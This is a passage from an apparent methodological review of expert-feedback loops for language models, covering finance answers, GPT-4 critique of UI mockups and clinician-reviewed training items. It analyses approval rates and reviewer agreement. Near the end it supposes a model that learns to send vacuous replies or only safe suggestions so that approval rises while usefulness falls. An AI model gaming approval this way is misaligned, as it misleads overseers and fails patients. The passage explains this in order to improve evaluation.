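Ling and colleagues tested the finance loop more independently, recruiting new professionals to judge the revised answers. Revisions based on critiques and on votes each scored an average of nearly half a point out of 10 higher than the originals.

Results on individual questions differed widely from that average. The original answer had the highest average rating on 18 of the 50 questions, close to the 17 or so expected by chance if all three versions were equally good, so revision didn't clearly improve the typical answer. Most of the gain came from weak originals, some of which improved by as much as 4 points, while answers originally rated 9 or 10 fell by 2.2 points on average. Ling and colleagues think unnecessary restructuring made the strong answers less specific, and recommend revising only answers below a set standard.

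This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The researchers report a correlation of −0.90 between an answer's original rating and its gain. The gain is the new rating minus the original one, so the correlation would be −0.71 even if the two ratings were uncorrelated and varied equally. An answer that happened to get generous ratings at first would seem to get worse, and the rating of one that started at 10 could not rise.

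The reviewers often disagreed about which version was best. Ling and colleagues describe 28 of the 50 questions (56%) as essentially split, and one version won more than 70% of the votes on only seven. With ten votes on a question, random picks would produce such a majority about 1% of the time, so reviewers saw real differences on a few questions. The 50 questions were the ones on which the first group had agreed most. Evidently, agreement on which chat model gave the best answer doesn't mean reviewers will agree on how to improve that answer. Questions that had divided the first group might have divided the second even more.

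Critique-based revision produced more tables and summaries, which reviewers had often asked for, but vote-based revision was better at removing irrelevant material. In one case, the vote-based method cut an answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the critique-based version kept much of the irrelevant material.

The vote-based method also used very little information from the reviewers. A language model received the winning answer and the two losing ones, and had to infer from them what good practice required. The study had no third version revised without votes or critiques, so much of the improvement might have come from asking a language model to improve a decent answer, which requires no panel.

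The loop produced a set of better answers and a stricter rubric, which product teams have since used to compare models and notice when one gets worse. That is a reasonable use of expert time, but it isn't evidence that training on such verdicts would produce a better model. The chat models stayed the same, so they would presumably make the same mistakes on the next question.

### Ratings that fell as the designs improved

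The ratings went down in an older loop. In *Generating Automatic Feedback on UI Mockups with Large Language Models*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) built a tool that uses GPT-4 to criticise mockups (drawings of app screens not yet programmed). The tool sends GPT-4 a text description of the screen and a list of design guidelines, and GPT-4 returns the violations it finds.

Twelve experienced designers each worked on three screens. They rated every suggestion for accuracy and helpfulness, revised the screen, and ran the tool again. When a designer dismissed a bad suggestion, the tool added it to the next prompt as an example of a mistake and prompted GPT-4 to explain why it was wrong.

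| Rating | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 52% | 39% |
| Partially accurate | 28% | 26% |
| Not accurate | 20% | 35% |
| Helpful or very helpful | 47% | 33% |

Duan and colleagues attribute the fall in approval to a harder task rather than a change in the tool's ability. They had chosen screens with obvious faults, and the designers fixed many of those faults in the first round. GPT-4 then had fewer real problems to find, but it kept searching and reported things that weren't wrong. If they are right, a team that measured progress by approval would wrongly conclude that the designers' feedback had made the tool worse.

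That explanation is plausible, but the designers' standard may also have changed. By the second round they knew what to expect from the tool, and some were tired of reading the same complaint about every icon. The feedback may also have failed to help. Five designers dismissed a complaint and then saw GPT-4 repeat it under another guideline. The first complaint might be that an unlabelled icon forces users to remember what it means, and the next that the same icon doesn't match the real world. A dismissal marked the complaint as wrong but didn't explain that common icons need no label.

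Three further tests would have distinguished between these explanations. Designers could have re-rated some first-round suggestions at the end, to show whether their standard had changed. The researchers could have run the tool on the revised screens without giving it the dismissed suggestions, to see whether that feedback improved or worsened its output. They could also have put known faults into the revised screens and counted how many GPT-4 found.

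The designers agreed only slightly in their verdicts. Agreement on the first-round suggestions was 0.155 for accuracy and 0.085 for helpfulness. Three other designers, who rated suggestions for 51 screens, had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.112 for accuracy and 0.100 for helpfulness. Any two of them gave the same accuracy rating about 46% of the time, compared with the 39% expected by chance from how often they used each rating. Duan and colleagues attribute this partly to suggestions such as "could be more user-friendly", on which designers can reasonably differ. One designer's dismissal is therefore a poor guide to what another would want. This is acceptable in a personal tool but would be a serious problem if developers pooled the dismissals to train a model for everyone.

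Models from 2025 also had trouble using feedback, even though text-only GPT-4 is long out of date and newer models can look at the screen. In *Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation* (Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025), language models drafted a scientific paper's section on earlier research, then revised it over several turns. Drafts rarely improved after explicit feedback. The models lost track of some points when the feedback contained several, made inconsistent edits that made the draft worse, and failed to follow even simple requests about length. Quality fell sharply when the preferences changed partway through. An automated evaluator wrote the feedback in the main runs, and 16 experts only checked its judgements, so clearer human comments might have worked better.

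### A pass rate and an outside test

Reviewers can also check training material before a model learns from it. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach a small model about changes in cancer guidelines. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write practice questions about cases where the small model rejected the current recommendation. It wrote 2,530 items in each of four formats, including one that asked for short answers and one that grouped several patients under a shared list of options.

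Ten reviewers with clinical or biomedical expertise checked a random 10% of the items in each round. They judged whether the patient's case was plausible, whether the answer matched the guideline, and whether the wrong options were clinically meaningful. The researchers used these judgments to revise the question-writing prompts, then generated new items and repeated the process until the pass rates stabilized. In the final audit, 94.8% of the checked items passed.

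If that audit covered about 1,012 of the 10,120 items, the 95% interval for the pass rate is about 93% to 96%, which is precise enough for most purposes. The researchers could correct or remove the failures that reviewers found, but not those in the 90% of items that nobody read. At the same failure rate, about 118 flawed items would have remained in each format. Simulated experiments suggest that a model can tolerate 5% errors fairly well when they are random, but many of these errors may have been the same mistake because they came from one model following one set of prompts.

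The reviewers' kappa was 0.85, far higher than the designers'. If this figure comes from the final audit, then for two reviewers who each passed 94.8% of the items, when one rejected an item, the other would also have rejected it 86% of the time. For clinicians A and B, the rate was only 50%. Agreement was probably easier for the reviewers because they had a definite question and could compare each item with the recommendation behind it.

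A stable pass rate shows that further revision no longer changes the verdicts much. The rate could stabilize because the items are good, because the prompts can't fix the remaining faults, or because the reviewers have grown used to those faults. Huang and colleagues report no pass rates for the earlier rounds, so readers can't see how much the reviews improved the items.

The pass rate measured whether an item was correct. The researchers separately tested whether the model had learned anything useful from the items, using 1,992 questions about cancer staging (how far a cancer has spread) with answers from a US cancer registry. Accuracy rose from 57.6% to 64.8% with the best format and to between 61.5% and 62.7% with the other three. All four formats had gone through the same reviews, yet the largest gain was nearly twice the smallest.

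The test can't show what the reviewers contributed, because the researchers didn't train a comparison model on unreviewed items. Outside tests can also go out of date. On an older set of lung cancer questions, the best format lowered the score from 32.7% to 23.2%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to an answer key based largely on guidelines that have since changed, so a correct answer could be marked wrong.

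The four loops are difficult to rank because they changed different things and chose different judges:

| | Woodrow and colleagues | Ling and colleagues | Duan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 13 to 15 assistants, at most four per round | 411 finance professionals | 12 designers | 10 clinical or biomedical reviewers |
| Verdict | Choose, edit or replace | Choose one of three, with comments | Rate, and dismiss if wrong | Pass or fail, with comments |
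| Overlap between reviewers | None | 3 to 11 per question | Three per screen in the first round | More than one per item |
| Agreement reported | None | Share of votes for the winner | 0.155 and 0.085 | Kappa of 0.85 |
| What changed | Model's weights | Answers and rubric | Prompt and screens | Question-writing prompts, then weights |
| Who judged the result | Ten course staff, blind | 100 new professionals, blind | The same 12 designers | Answer key from a cancer registry |

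### Why a rising approval rate is not enough

Approval can rise from round to round without any learning from the reviewers' verdicts. Du and colleagues asked their three linguists to judge edits that human writers had already made to documents, one round of revision at a time. The linguists accepted 52% of the edits in the first round, 62% in the second and 70% in the third, though their verdicts could not have influenced the edits. Later edits may have been smaller and safer, or the linguists may have become more lenient. The third round also covered only 20 of the 30 documents, because the rest had fewer rounds of revision.

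The linguists' acceptance of the model's own edits rose from 49% to 67% in the second round, then fell to 57%. Comparison with the human-written edits suggests that most of the rise would have happened in a second round even if the loop had not improved the model's edits.

A falling rate can mislead in the same way. At Stanford, assistants chose the researchers' model for 29.7% of answers in the second round and 16.3% in the third. But their rate of choosing GPT-4o, which was not trained in the loop, also fell, from 21.1% to 14.8%. The third round was the first in a new term, with a new group of assistants and a different assignment, and these changes probably explain much of the fall.

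Approval rates also don't measure what a model leaves out. Duan and colleagues asked 12 other designers to look for faults in the 12 screens without the tool. Together, the designers and GPT-4 found 100 faults. Of GPT-4's 63 suggestions, 38 were helpful, an approval rate of 60%, but it missed 62 of the faults. The average designer working alone found about a third of them. If the developers had trained GPT-4 to make only its ten safest suggestions, its approval rate might have risen to 90% or more, but it would have missed at least 90 faults.

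Few clinicians would reject a draft reply such as "Please book an appointment so that we can discuss this," so a model trained on their approvals could learn to send it to every patient. The approval rate would rise while the drafts became useless. The clinic could catch this by tracking how many drafts answer the patient's question.

Suppose the clinic's approval rate has risen from 80% to 90% over five rounds. By having the panel judge two extra sets of drafts, mixed in without labels, the clinic can divide the rise into three parts:

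| Drafts | When judged | Approved | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, first-round messages | First round | 80% | |
| Old model, first-round messages | Today | 84% | +4 points, from a more lenient standard |
| Old model, today's messages | Today | 87% | +3 points, from easier messages |
| New model, today's messages | Today | 90% | +3 points, from a better model |

In this example, less than a third of the rise comes from the model, and even that part may include mistakes that have become harder to notice. The model's part would also be hard to confirm. If the two models' drafts get different verdicts on 13% of the messages, the panel would have to judge both versions of about 550 messages before the 95% interval for a 3-point gain excluded zero.

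Asking clinicians which of the two drafts they would rather send is quicker. If their preference were as strong as the one in the Stanford test, about 130 independent choices would be enough to distinguish it from chance. Those choices would show which model the clinicians prefer, but not whether either draft was fit to send.
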